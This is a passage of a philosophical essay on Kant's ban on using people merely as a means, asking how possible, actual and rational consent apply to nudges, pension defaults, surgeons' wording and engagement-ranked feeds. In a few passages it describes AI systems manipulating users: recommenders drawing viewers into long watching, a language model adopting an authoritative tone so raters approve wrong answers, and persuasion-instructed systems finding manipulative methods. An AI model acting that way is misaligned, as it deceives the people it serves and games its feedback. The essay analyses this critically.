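# Nudging, manipulation and AI steering judged by whether the person could, did or would rationally consent

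## What do mere use, nudging and manipulation mean?

Immanuel Kant's (1724–1804) Formula of Humanity forbids one person to use another merely as a means. Many later philosophers explain this prohibition through consent. They hold that whether using a person wrongs her depends on whether she could agree to it, did agree, or could rationally agree. The same question arises whenever one party tries to steer another's choice, for example through the layout of a canteen or the order of posts in a social media feed. People seldom hear about the steering beforehand, and they often serve someone else's purpose by going along with it.

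### Using a person and merely using her

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant commands each of us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By humanity he means the capacity to set ends and choose the means to them. He holds that things have worth only relative to somebody who wants them, whereas persons are ends in themselves, which limits what anyone may do with them.

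Using a person is not wrong in itself, and "mere use" refers to the wrongful kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of customers who use waiters to get food and waiters who use customers to get tips, which nobody objects to. Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* cites a similar example from Kant, in which you use a mason to build a house and the mason uses you to earn money. But if a diner orders the same meal intending to slip out without paying, most people would say that he just used the waiter.

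Kant treats the command as absolute, so a surgeon may not cut up one unwilling patient even to save five others. But avoiding mere use is not enough to make an action right, because a person can wrong another without using him, for instance by showing him contempt. A nudge could therefore pass every test of mere use and still be wrong for another reason.

### The lender who cannot agree

Kant wrote little about what turns use into mere use, and much of the modern debate comes from a few lines in the *Groundwork* (4:429–430, in the standard numbering). They describe a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to pay it back, knowing that he never will. Kant writes that such a man will see right away that he wants to use another human being merely as a means, and gives two reasons. The lender cannot agree to the way the borrower treats him, and he does not "contain in himself the end"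 of the action, meaning that he does not share the borrower's purpose. A lender who agrees to an honest loan takes on the borrower's purpose of using the money for a while, but this lender does not know that the borrower wants to keep it.

The word "consent" here is partly a translator's choice. In Kleingeld's translation the lender cannot "consent to" the borrower's behaviour, in Mary Gregor's he cannot "agree to" it, and in another he cannot "be in harmony with" it. All three say "cannot possibly". Kant adds that the conflict is even plainer in attacks on people's freedom and property, where the attacker disregards that his victims are rational beings who must be able to share the end of his action.

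Kant's text leaves open in what sense the lender cannot agree. Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), notes that Kant scholars have drawn three kinds of criterion from the example, based on possible, actual and rational consent. The false promise is wrong under all three, but for different reasons.

On the possible consent reading, someone merely uses another person if he treats her in a way that denies her the opportunity to agree or refuse. The lender agrees to a loan, but the borrower's real scheme is not a loan, and the lender can't refuse that scheme because the lie hides it from him. The best-known versions of this reading are Onora O'Neill's and Christine Korsgaard's.

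On the actual consent reading, someone merely uses a person if they do not make the use depend on that person's genuine, actual consent. The lender agreed to part with his money for a time but never agreed to part with it for good, and the borrower went ahead without that agreement. Kleingeld defends an account of this type.

On the rational consent reading, which Derek Parfit made prominent, using a person is mere use if she could not rationally agree to it, whether or not anyone asked her. An ordinary lender, for example, wants his money back, perhaps to pay rent or buy groceries. He could not rationally agree to a loan that the borrower will never repay, because agreeing would help defeat his own ends.

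This last verdict depends on facts about the lender's life. Suppose the borrower needs the money for an operation that will save his daughter, and the lender is so rich that he would hardly notice the loss. The lender might then have enough reason to give him the money, and on the rational consent reading the borrower may have done nothing wrong. On the other two readings he is just as guilty, since he still lied and took the money without the lender's agreement to what he was doing. Kant's example cannot by itself show which reading is right, because all three readings give the same verdict on its ordinary form.

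### Choice architecture and nudges

The vocabulary of nudging comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, begin with Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large city school system. Without changing the menu, she has some schools put the desserts first, others last and others in a separate line. Some have French fries at eye level, and some have carrot sticks. By rearranging the food she can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as 25 per cent. (Carolyn is an invention, and so is her figure; it illustrates the idea and is no evidence for it.)

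Thaler and Sunstein call someone in Carolyn's position a choice architect, a person responsible for organising the context in which others decide. That context, the choice architecture, includes the order of the options, the defaults, the wording and what stands out. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) describes it as an environment with many features, "noticed and unnoticed", that can influence a decision. Carolyn cannot avoid the role. She could try to lay out the food so that the children pick what they would have picked on their own, but what they pick depends on the layout, so there may be no independent choice to match. She could also arrange the dishes at random, but then the children at some schools would eat worse than those at others.

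A nudge is any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but a ban on junk food isn't one, since it forbids an option.

The definition is wide enough to include nudges that the chooser doesn't know about or doesn't benefit from. Thaler and Sunstein recommend only nudges that leave people better off by their own judgment, a policy they call libertarian paternalism. But a manager who put sweets at eye level in return for a supplier's bribe (an option suggested by Carolyn's more mischievous friends) would also be nudging the children. The definition also covers influences that work in different ways, such as a label with nutrition facts, a pre-ticked box, and the housefly etched into the urinals at Schiphol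 Airport, which cut spillage by 80 per cent in the airport's own trials.

Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge affects real people even though a perfectly rational chooser would ignore it. Much of the moral worry about nudging starts from that remark. If the order of the dishes is no reason to eat carrots, a child who eats them because of the order has not eaten them for a reason, or at least not for that one.

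When some influence is unavoidable, its mere presence is not wrong, but a choice architect who picks one influence over another for a purpose still has to justify that choice. Some defenders of nudging argue that because something has to go at eye level, deliberately choosing what goes there cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good reply. Passengers on a packed subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not mean Jones may deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes, so that the rival is late for his interview.

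### Three accounts of manipulation

When we say that someone manipulated a friend, we are usually accusing them of wrongdoing, and often implying that they used the friend. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what the difference is. Most of their proposals fall roughly into three groups.

Some accounts define manipulation as bypassing reason, which means influencing a person without engaging her own reasoning about the choice. Subliminal advertising would be a pure case if it worked as popularly believed. Few everyday influences bypass deliberation so completely, and Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a less demanding test, on which manipulation is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Nagging is a problem for this definition because many people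 would call it manipulative even though it is easy to notice. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, since a graphic warning about smoking or a smart suit at a job interview would then count as manipulative.

Others see manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets his target to adopt a false belief, feel an emotion that the situation does not warrant, or pay too much attention to a minor point. Iago, who fills Othello with groundless suspicion, is the standard example. Supporters of this account disagree about whether the belief or feeling must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator need only think it is. They also have difficulty accounting for peer pressure and emotional blackmail, where the target may have no false beliefs.

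Pressure is the remaining candidate for what makes influence manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The physician has attached a penalty to refusal that is too small to count as coercion but still changes what the patient does. Most writers who discuss such cases claim only that pressure is one of several forms of manipulation.

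These accounts can imply different verdicts on the same sentence. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Suppose a surgeon picks the first wording because she thinks the operation is best. She applies no pressure. If the patient does not notice that the wording affects his choice, she has influenced him covertly. It is harder to say whether she has tricked him, because her figure is true and any fault lies in how much weight he gives it. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which nudges are manipulative.

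### Why consent does not simply excuse manipulation

Even if a person agreed, she may still have been used merely as a means, because manipulation can invalidate her agreement. Asking whether she agreed therefore does not avoid these disputes. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid, and often list freedom from manipulation among the conditions of informed consent. Bromwich and Millum observe that most people accept something similar about lies. Kleingeld calls consent "spurious" when manipulation or deception has produced it, and on her account only genuine consent counts.

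So the surgeon cannot defend her wording by pointing to the patient's signature. If her wording helped get him to sign, we have to know whether it was manipulative before we can judge how much the signature counts as consent, and that is the question she was using the signature to answer. The signature also covers only the operation, because nobody asked him to consent to the way she talked him into it.

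Consent can still matter when the influence itself didn't produce it. Thaler and Sunstein remark that many smokers, drinkers and overeaters will pay other people to help them make better decisions. A smoker who pays a friend to nag her agrees before the nagging starts, so the nagging played no part in getting her consent. On the pressure account, her friend may still be manipulating her, but with her permission. Much of the difficulty with nudges and feeds is that people rarely agree to them beforehand in this way.

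### Four cases

A first example is an employer who enrols every new worker in a retirement savings plan unless the worker opts out. According to UChicago News, Thaler observed that in the early days of 401(k) plans (US workplace retirement accounts), many workers failed to join even when the employer offered generous matching contributions, because joining involved too many decisions and too much financial jargon. People tend to stay with the default, so automatic enrolment can raise savings a great deal. The worker can leave and probably gains by staying, but may never have made a decision that could be called agreement.

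The second case is the surgeon who gives the 90 per cent figure. Her patient makes a decision and says yes out loud, but he does not know why she phrased the odds as she did.

In the third case, a platform ranks a feed for engagement. Its algorithm tries out posts, notifications and layouts, and keeps whichever hold people's attention longest. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation finds it plausible that such a process could settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Perhaps nobody at the company intended these influences or even knows of them. They primarily serve the company's purpose, which makes the feed a more troubling case than a pension plan.

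The last is an AI system that argues with a person. It gives her reasons that she can read and answer, so it appears to be engaged in rational persuasion, which philosophers contrast with manipulation. But its operator may have instructed it to persuade her of a particular conclusion, and the same entry considers it more than plausible that AI systems instructed to influence people will find ways of doing so that we would otherwise count as manipulation. She can end the conversation whenever she likes, but she may be unable to tell whether the system gave her an argument because it is sound or because it works on people like her.

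## Is a person who is nudged being used at all?

To use a person merely as a means, one must be using her as a means. Kleingeld calls this point trivial but adds that people sometimes overlook it. It matters for nudges because a canteen manager who moves the carrots to eye level for the children's own good is not obviously using the children for anything. If he isn't, he cannot be using them merely as a means, regardless of what they did or could agree to.

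### What it takes to use someone

Benefiting from another person is not enough to count as using them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing on her usual route does not seem to be using him. Reacting to someone is not enough either, since a man who frowns at an unwelcome visitor may only be showing how he feels.

The philosopher Samuel Kerstein holds that you use another person when you intentionally do something to her to achieve one of your ends, and you intend her presence or participation to contribute to that end. A passenger who boards a bus to get across town uses the driver, and a woman who lies to her husband to keep his birthday party a surprise uses her husband. The second condition excludes cases in which the other person is only in the way. Suppose an usher at a concert pushes a spectator aside to reach a small child who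 is about to fall through a balcony railing. She does something to the spectator to achieve her end, but she isn't using the spectator, because she doesn't intend the spectator's presence or participation to help her reach the child.

Kerstein's definition still covers people who are only trying to help. For example, a physician who treats a patient to save his life counts as using him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Derek Parfit found this implausible, while others accept it and point to a physician who uses a patient in a drug study to improve that patient's condition.

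Kleingeld looks instead at the agent's practical reasoning, which leads from an end to an action. You use someone if and only if, in that reasoning, they serve to realise or promote your ends. Her example is a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a large bag, but is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. On Kleingeld's account she isn't using him, because as far as she knows there is only a bag, though an onlooker might say she is using him as a seat.

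### The unconscious jogger

A jogger collapses in a park, unconscious and not breathing, and a passerby gives her CPR. She can neither agree nor refuse. If the passerby is using her, he is doing so without her consent, and a simple version of either the possible or the actual consent reading makes him guilty of mere use. That can't be right. (The rational consent reading has no such trouble, since she has every reason to agree to being saved.)

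One possible repair is to count someone as merely using another person only if he himself made her unable to consent. The passerby did not knock the jogger out, so he would not be merely using her. The problem is that a man who assaults someone drugged by a third person would not count as merely using her either.

Kleingeld solves the problem better by denying that the passerby uses the jogger at all. His end is to save her life, and his means is CPR. Kleingeld attributes the puzzle partly to two influential translations, by H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, in which Kant forbids "treating" humanity merely as a means. The German verb means "using", which is narrower. The passerby treats the jogger in some way, but that doesn't mean he uses her.

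Now suppose a different man searches the parks for collapsed joggers because he wants to become famous as a hero. He gives the jogger the same CPR and saves her life. Yet on Kleingeld's account he uses her, and merely uses her, because she is a means to his fame and he would never have made his plan depend on her agreement. The two rescuers differ only in their aims, and two nudgers can differ in the same way.

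### Two identical pension defaults

Suppose Anna and Ben each run a firm that automatically enrols new workers in the same pension fund, using identical forms. Anna does it because she wants her workers to have enough to live on when they retire. Ben does it because the fund pays him a fee for every worker who stays in. The fee costs the workers nothing.

By Kerstein's definition, Anna and Ben both use their workers, since each needs the workers to stay enrolled. There are three sets of reasons for saying that only Ben uses his.

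Kaufmann addresses this question most directly, in *Well-being and using persons*. On his definition, A uses B if A interacts with B in the belief that B's participation can help with one of A's ends, and that end "points away" from B. In one of his examples, a man pretends to have forgotten something, goes back to a shop and secretly buys the scarf his companion admired. He misleads her, but his goal is her well-being, so he does not use her. Anna also aims at something good for the people she is steering. Ben's goal is his own income, and he could describe that goal without mentioning the people being steered.

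By Kleingeld's test, Anna resembles the passerby in the park, because her end is the workers' security and her means is the default. Someone might object that she uses the workers' inertia, and Kleingeld notes that for Kant, using part of a person's body can amount to using the person. But the passerby relies on the jogger's heart and lungs in much the same way, so if relying on a feature of someone in order to help her were enough to count as using her, he would be using the jogger too.

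Parfit's support is less clear. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) holds that we treat people as a means when we make any use of their abilities, activities or other features, which may well include the inertia of Anna's workers. His later doubt about the physician suggests otherwise. He also thinks we do not treat someone *merely* as a means if a relevant moral belief governs our treatment of her in an important way, or if we choose to bear some burden for her sake. So even if Anna is using her workers, she need not be merely using them.

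Ben can be using his workers even though they benefit from the default. Kaufmann's main example is Vladimir Nabokov's novella *The Enchanter*, in which a man marries a terminally ill woman to get custody of her daughter. He is using his wife even though he is attentive to her and she seems to die more happily than she would have without him.

The end does not have to be selfish either, which matters for public policy because some nudges mainly benefit third parties. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention that changing organ donor forms from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations because of inertia and the effort of switching. An official who makes this change to save patients' lives may be acting admirably, but her end is to help the patients rather than the people whose inertia she relies on. By Kaufmann's definition she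 is therefore using those people, and she faces a question about consent that Anna does not.

Anna may still be doing something wrong. Kaufmann says that paternalism can be wrong for reasons other than using people, and *Using People Well, Treating People Badly*, a Kantian research project at Lancaster University, lists it among the forms of mistreatment that go beyond using people as instruments. Perhaps Anna thinks her workers are too foolish to plan for old age, and they would resent that if they knew.

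A benevolent nudger may even be manipulating people. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps other people see their own reasons for acting. He counts a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food to promote healthy choices as a manipulator, even though she means well. If Klenk and Kaufmann are both right, a nudger can manipulate people without using them, and critics who accuse purely benevolent nudgers of merely using people are making the wrong complaint.

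### Mixed motives

Most real employers are probably somewhere between Anna and Ben. Clara wants her workers to retire comfortably and is also glad of the fee. By Kleingeld's test she uses them, because they serve one of her ends, even if it is not her only one. Kaufmann's position is less clear. His definition mentions only "one of" the agent's ends, which suggests that Clara uses her workers, but he also writes that a user is not acting for the other person's sake "at all", and Clara is acting partly for theirs.

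Parfit offers a more practical test, which is to ask what Clara would do if her two aims conflicted. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods give the best data, regardless of the pain, and the other uses only painless methods, though she knows they work less well. Both use their animals, but only the first merely uses them. If the most effective method in one experiment happens to be painless, the second scientist still isn't merely using her animals when she chooses it, because she would have given it up if it had hurt them. So we should ask whether Clara would drop the default if the fund raised both its charges to workers and her fee.

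This standard is easy to meet. Parfit recounts that bandits held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to give up. Parfit says that they did not treat her merely as a means, even if they acted wrongly. By the same reasoning, a fund manager who skimmed his clients' savings but on principle never took more than half would not be treating them merely as a means. Kleingeld's condition is much stricter because it requires the use to depend on the other person's actual consent.

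A bad attitude also doesn't necessarily make an action wrong. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine and would rob her if it were worth the trouble. He treats her merely as a means, but he does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. Kleingeld similarly says that the man who wants to be a hero acts on an impermissible maxim, or general principle, but that saving the jogger is permissible. She compares him to Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the honest price out of self-interest. Ben might likewise be merely using his workers through a default that anyone may permissibly set, so a regulator could approve the default and still think badly of him.

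### Who does the using when software steers?

Anna, Ben and Clara all know what they are doing, but possibly no one behind a feed ranked for engagement does. Carroll and colleagues discuss AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, and they distinguish four things that are often grouped together as "manipulation".

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Suppose that a post changes a user's tastes and that she then clicks more often. There is a path from the system's action through the user's state to its reward, so it has an incentive to change her. It may never act on that incentive, for example because it had too little data or training to discover it.
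- **Intent.** A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a system stumbling on a harmful trick while trying things out. They make no claim about minds or moral status, and they insist that designers remain responsible.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
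- **Harm.** On one definition they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. For a feed this means deciding what "without it" is: posts in date order, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all.

Any of these can occur without the others. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't change their beliefs. But a recommender that maximises engagement could learn to draw people into a long video series that they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. A language model that learns from human approval might adopt an authoritative tone because it makes raters more likely to approve wrong answers. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out unintended manipulation of this sort. They did not claim to have demonstrated it,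 and they found no agreed way to measure a system's intent.

Suppose a recommender does learn the trick with the video series. One answer is that the company is using the viewer, since it set the objective and earns money from her attention. The company might protest that it didn't know about the trick. Kleingeld accepts a similar excuse from the woman at the festival, but that woman did not know there was a person underneath her. The company knows that it is dealing with people and that their attention brings in revenue, and is ignorant only of the method. Viewers therefore serve its ends in its own reasoning, which is all Kleingeld's definition of use requires. Klenk's account of manipulation also points to the company, although he writes about individuals influencing one another. He allows for unintentional manipulation, and engineers who keep whatever ranking holds attention, without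 caring whether it gives viewers any reason to watch, look negligent in his sense.

Sometimes it is more accurate to say that the deployer, the business that puts someone else's system to work, is using the person. If a shop rents a language model and instructs it to sell mattresses, the customer serves the shop's end of selling mattresses, while the model's developer may never have thought about mattress buyers. If the developer's income depends on how much the shop's customers buy, both businesses could be using the same customer.

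The remaining candidate is the system itself. A system that plans to get more clicks by changing the viewer looks a little like an agent that reasons about her as a means to its end. But on Kleingeld's account, mere use also depends on whether the agent makes the use conditional on consent *as a matter of moral principle*, and Kleingeld stresses that Kant commands agents to assess their own principles. If a recommender has no moral principles, it fails to adopt this one only in the trivial sense that any machine without principles does, such as a slot machine.

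How much this matters depends on whether an account focuses on the agent or on the person affected, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the patient. In its example, a salesman threatens to reveal something about his office manager's private life unless she gets him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone in the office already knows it, so she takes the threat for a bad joke and gladly gets him the leads. On a patient-focused account, he has not merely used her, because she agreed freely and knew what the leads were for. On an agent-focused account, he may well have merely used her, because he had good reason to believe he was forcing her.

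Kleingeld's version of the actual consent reading is agent-focused, so we can use it to condemn the feed only if the company or the people who run it act on a principle. The possible and rational consent readings are usually patient-focused, so we can ask whether the viewer had a chance to refuse, or enough reason to agree, without first identifying who is responsible.

Even so, a patient-focused reading still needs a user. It determines when use becomes mere use, and all the definitions of use above refer to something the agent intends or believes. A falling branch can knock a woman down without her consent, but it does not use her. In the case of the feed, the company uses her because it plans to profit from her attention. The company, or the deployer where there is one, is therefore the best candidate for the user on all three readings. If we named the system as the only user, we would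 have nobody to judge on agent-focused readings, and the company would profit without being blamed.

### Is using her data using her?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a company that uses information about someone's social media activity is using that person. Parfit's broad definition suggests that it is, since clicking on posts is one of a person's activities. If so, the ban on mere use would extend to how technology companies handle data. The same question arises for biobanks that store people's cells.

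Kaufmann's definition suggests that nudging often doesn't use the person nudged. He describes a helicopter pilot who needs firm ground in a muddy region, looks for people out walking, and lands close to where they have been. The pilot learns from the walkers, but his landing is unlikely to affect them, so Kaufmann concludes that he is not interacting with them in the relevant sense and does not use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case in which lost hikers secretly follow a stranger down a mountain. It describes them as using his knowledge of the terrain, although they don't affect him either.

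A company that studies one woman's clicks to decide what to show other people is much like the case of the pilot and the hikers, and whether it is using her depends on the definition. If it uses her clicks to rank her own feed, whether studying them counts as using her matters less, because the company is also acting on her to hold her attention. It would be using her even if it had guessed her tastes without any data.

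## Can a person consent to an influence that is hidden from her?

If a company uses a woman when it ranks her feed to hold her attention, the next question on the possible consent reading is whether she has any opportunity to agree or refuse. She seems to have none if she doesn't know that anyone is steering her. This is the most direct Kantian argument against covert nudges. It works well against influences that depend on secrecy, but is much weaker against influences that people fail to notice.

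### Why deception and coercion rule out consent

Kant says that the deceived lender "cannot possibly" agree. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that this means more than that he does not or would not agree. Suppose a thief steals something that its owner was about to give him as a present. The owner may not mind, but the thief has still used him merely as a means. So the test is whether the way the agent acts makes agreement impossible, not whether the victim minds.

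As Fahmy explains in *Never Merely as a Means*, Onora O'Neill holds that people can consent only if they can dissent, and that they can dissent only if they can avert or change what is going to happen by withholding their consent and cooperation. Deception and coercion both take away that ability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a repairman lies to a customer about what is wrong with his refrigerator and gets him to authorise an expensive repair. The customer can refuse the repair but not the lie, because he doesn't know he is being lied to. A mugger's victim knows what is going on, but she will lose her money whether or not she hands it over.

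O'Neill applies this test to the agent's maxim. She writes, in a passage that Kleingeld quotes, that using another as a mere means is acting "on a maxim that the other cannot also adopt". The borrower's maxim is roughly to get money by falsely promising to repay it. The lender cannot join in that plan and also be deceived by it.

Korsgaard applies the test to the action itself. Suppose the lender knows the promise is false but wants the borrower to have the money. If he says so and hands it over, he is making a gift. If he hands it over silently, he is only pretending to accept the promise. He has not accepted a false promise in either case, because nobody can accept a promise while knowing that it is false.

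Korsgaard derives a general test from this. A person cannot assent to what you are trying to do if it could no longer really be happening once she was fully aware of your plan and able to prevent it. Assent therefore requires knowledge of what is going on and "some power over the proceedings". An action fails the test if its nature and effectiveness depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness.

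Korsgaard also asks whether the other person can choose to contribute to the agent's end. The deceived lender can't, because he doesn't know what that end is, even if he would have been happy to let the borrower keep the money. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard compares such a lie to stealing someone's voter registration card and voting for the candidate she would have chosen anyway, which gives the same result but deprives her of her vote.

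### The argument from concealment

These accounts suggest a short argument against covert nudges.

1. A person can consent to an influence only if she knows what someone is doing to her and could avert it by refusing.
2. A covert nudge withholds that knowledge from her.
3. So she cannot consent to a covert nudge.

To infer mere use from this, we must add that the nudger is using her. If Anna, who enrols her workers in a pension plan purely for their own good, isn't using them, the argument can't show that she is merely using them. Korsgaard would probably object that Anna could still be using them, since Korsgaard thinks one can use a person as a tool even for that person's own good.

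Nobody knows everything about what she agrees to, which raises the question of how much she must know to consent. The philosopher Tom Dougherty holds that deception prevents valid consent when it concerns a "dealbreaker", roughly a fact that would have led the person to refuse if she had known it. *Not What I Agreed To*, which discusses consent to sex, rejects this view and argues that people may keep some dealbreakers private from a partner.

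Many nudges would do quite well by Dougherty's standard. Few workers would probably leave a good pension plan on learning that their employer had chosen the default because people tend to stick with defaults. But Dougherty's standard concerns a worker's consent to the plan, while the argument from concealment concerns her consent to how she was led to join it. The standard also depends on what she would have done had she known, which Korsgaard considers irrelevant.

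Being able to avoid the result of a covert nudge does not amount to being able to refuse the influence. Defenders of nudging could argue that people always have the power to refuse, because a nudge must by definition be easy to avoid. A child can walk past the carrots and take the fries. The carrots stay at eye level, but he has withheld his cooperation and the nudge has failed, so he is much better off than the victim of a mugging. But the refrigerator customer could have turned down the repair just as easily. He couldn't turn it down on the grounds that the repairman was lying, because he didn't know about the lie. Similarly, a child who doesn't know about the arrangement can't refuse the carrots on the grounds that someone is steering him towards them.

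The premise that a covert nudge withholds knowledge is harder to defend. An influence can be covert in its presence, aim or method, and many nudges are covert in only some of these ways. A man using the urinals at Schiphol can see the fly, which works only if he sees it, but he may not know that the airport put it there to improve his aim. A worker can read on her enrolment form that she is in the plan unless she opts out, but she may not know how strongly defaults affect people.

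Keeping something from a person is also different from not telling her. Suppose an economist who has studied defaults for twenty years joins Anna's firm. Nobody explains the default to her, but she fully understands it and can easily opt out. The new colleague at the next desk has never heard of defaults. Did Anna withhold knowledge from the colleague but not from the economist?

In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn (2022) distinguishes patient-centred from agent-centred accounts of possible consent. A patient-centred account looks at the condition of the person affected, so the economist can consent and her colleague perhaps cannot. An agent-centred account looks at the agent's maxim, which is the same for both. The simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia leaves maxims out, but Kahn argues that O'Neill's and Korsgaard's own accounts are agent-centred. That makes their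 accounts easier for a choice architect like Anna to apply, because she can't find out what each worker understands about defaults, but she can ask herself whether her plan relies on their not understanding.

### Influence that goes unnoticed and influence that has to

Anna can use Korsgaard's test to answer. Suppose she adds a note to the form: "We enrol everyone automatically because people tend to stay where they start, and we want you to save." Most workers would probably stay in. Experimenters have studied whether announcements like this weaken a nudge. But even if some workers left, Anna would still be enrolling people who don't object, which is what she set out to do, so her default doesn't depend on going unnoticed, though it may.

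A restaurant owner puts a £400 bottle of wine on the list to make the £90 bottle below it look reasonable. He doesn't expect to sell the £400 bottle. Nothing on the list is false, and diners don't have to buy wine. If he printed his reason next to the price, some diners might still order the £90 bottle because they like it, but not because he had made it look cheap. His plan depends on their ignorance in a way that Anna's does not.

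The wine list doesn't depend on the diner's ignorance in quite the way a lie does, though. A lie that the hearer sees through no longer deceives her, so her knowledge changes what kind of action it is. If the diner knows how the owner put the wine list together, it loses its effect but is still a wine list. Korsgaard speaks of an action's "nature and efficacy" together, which leaves some doubt about cases where knowledge would change only the efficacy. The better view is that the owner fails Korsgaard's test, because we have to describe his action by what he is trying to do, and he is trying to do more than list wines.

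Two people can therefore say the same words and get different verdicts. One surgeon tells her patient that 90 per cent of patients survive because she finds that kinder, and she would gladly add that 10 per cent die. Another leaves out the 10 per cent because she fears her patient would refuse the operation if he thought about it. Only the second surgeon relies on her patient not noticing the omission. Ben's pension fund pays him for each worker who stays in. He might never mention his fee because it hasn't occurred to him that anyone would care. But if he keeps quiet because he expects workers who found out to leave, he clearly fails the test.

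The forgetful Ben may still have done something wrong. Korsgaard also writes that anyone who wants another person's help with an end must lay out the facts and ask for it. Ben's workers contribute to his income without getting to decide whether to, whatever his reason for not telling them. Korsgaard presents this demand and her test for assent as parts of a single account, but they lead to different conclusions about this version of Ben.

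If we took the demand strictly, however, very little ordinary conversation would meet it. Korsgaard counts tidying up an anecdote, or placing "a certain emphasis" to get the reaction we want, among the everyday temptations to control other people. She concedes in a note that every argument needs some presentation, and that someone who loves or admires the speaker may never hear it without emphasis or style. A surgeon must mention one of the two figures first. It is more useful to ask whether she relies on the patient's ignorance than whether she has disclosed every influence, because avoiding that reliance is a standard she can meet.

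### Secrecy for the person's own good

Korsgaard's discussion of paternalistic lies suggests that benefit to the person rarely excuses an influence that works only in secret. She holds that lies and force violate people's autonomy in the same way, so we may lie to someone for her own good only in the kinds of cases where we could also use force. In these cases, the person's ability to reason is absent or severely impaired, for example by mental illness or drunkenness. Many people lie to friends who are merely upset, though they would never lock them in a room.

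Korsgaard makes an exception for children. We may tell them encouraging lies about how well they are doing, and we use force on them to an extent that would be outrageous with adults. Even if Carolyn's arrangement of the desserts in her school canteens worked only because the children didn't notice it, she could defend it by saying that schools already make many decisions for them. The manager of an office canteen couldn't use this defence, because the customers are adults.

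Someone who nudges his customers toward healthier food can't show that they are incapable of choosing for themselves by pointing out how badly they eat. Korsgaard tells of a physician who gave a patient a terrible diagnosis, after which the patient killed himself. The physician resolved never to tell patients the truth about such things again. Korsgaard replies that the patient may have been out of his mind with despair, but that disagreeing with his decision is not evidence that he was. Likewise, a nudger's view that people save too little is not evidence that they are incapable of deciding how much to save.

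### Agreeing to the policy instead of the nudge

Perhaps we should look for consent to a general policy of nudging rather than to each nudge. A diner who never notices where the carrots are might have agreed to let the canteen arrange its food to encourage healthy eating. She might even have asked the staff not to tell her how they do it.

Korsgaard responds to critics who make a similar proposal about lies, that a person can agree in advance to be deceived. She answers that agreeing to remain uninformed is different from agreeing to be deceived. A patient can tell his doctor, "Don't tell me if I am fatally ill, even if I ask," but if he later asks, he can't be certain that the doctor will answer truthfully. If he instead agreed to be lied to without specifying a subject, Korsgaard questions whether he would still trust the doctor, and without his trust the lies would not work.

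Many nudges don't need trust. The diner can know that the staff are trying to influence her and still take whatever is at eye level, because the layout doesn't depend on her believing what anyone says. She can therefore consent in advance to the layout more easily than to being lied to. The surgeon's wording is closer to a lie because it depends on the patient's trust. If he had asked her to phrase everything so that he would choose what she thought best, he would have reason to discount whatever she said.

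Advance consent can also be too general. A person who agrees to "Make my life better however you like" can foresee almost nothing about what will happen to her. Consent to one position of one tray, on the other hand, is more specific than anybody needs. Consent to a kind of nudge, such as defaults for retirement savings, seems about right, because a worker can foresee what she is allowing and can withdraw if she dislikes it. O'Neill's version works at roughly this level, since a maxim is a general principle. Workers could adopt the maxim of enrolling everyone who doesn't object, but not the maxim of keeping them in by hiding a fee from them. The result depends heavily on how the maxim is worded, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* calls it "notoriously difficult" to specify what Kant means by a maxim.

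A government can announce a policy without letting people refuse it. Kant has a separate test of publicity, which asks whether you could announce your maxim without defeating your own purpose. In Kant's example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether your friend is at home. Korsgaard points out that you could publicly announce that you lie to murderers in this situation and the lie would still work, because the murderer thinks you don't know what he is. So the lie passes the publicity test, although on her reading it is still the kind of act that the Formula of Humanity rules out. Similarly, a government could publish a policy of nudging shoppers, and a shopper could read it and still not recognise a nudge when she met one. If she also can't opt out, she knows about the policy but has no power over it. Even a vote may not give her that power, because she may have voted against the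 policy and lost.

### The surprise party and the life-saving lie

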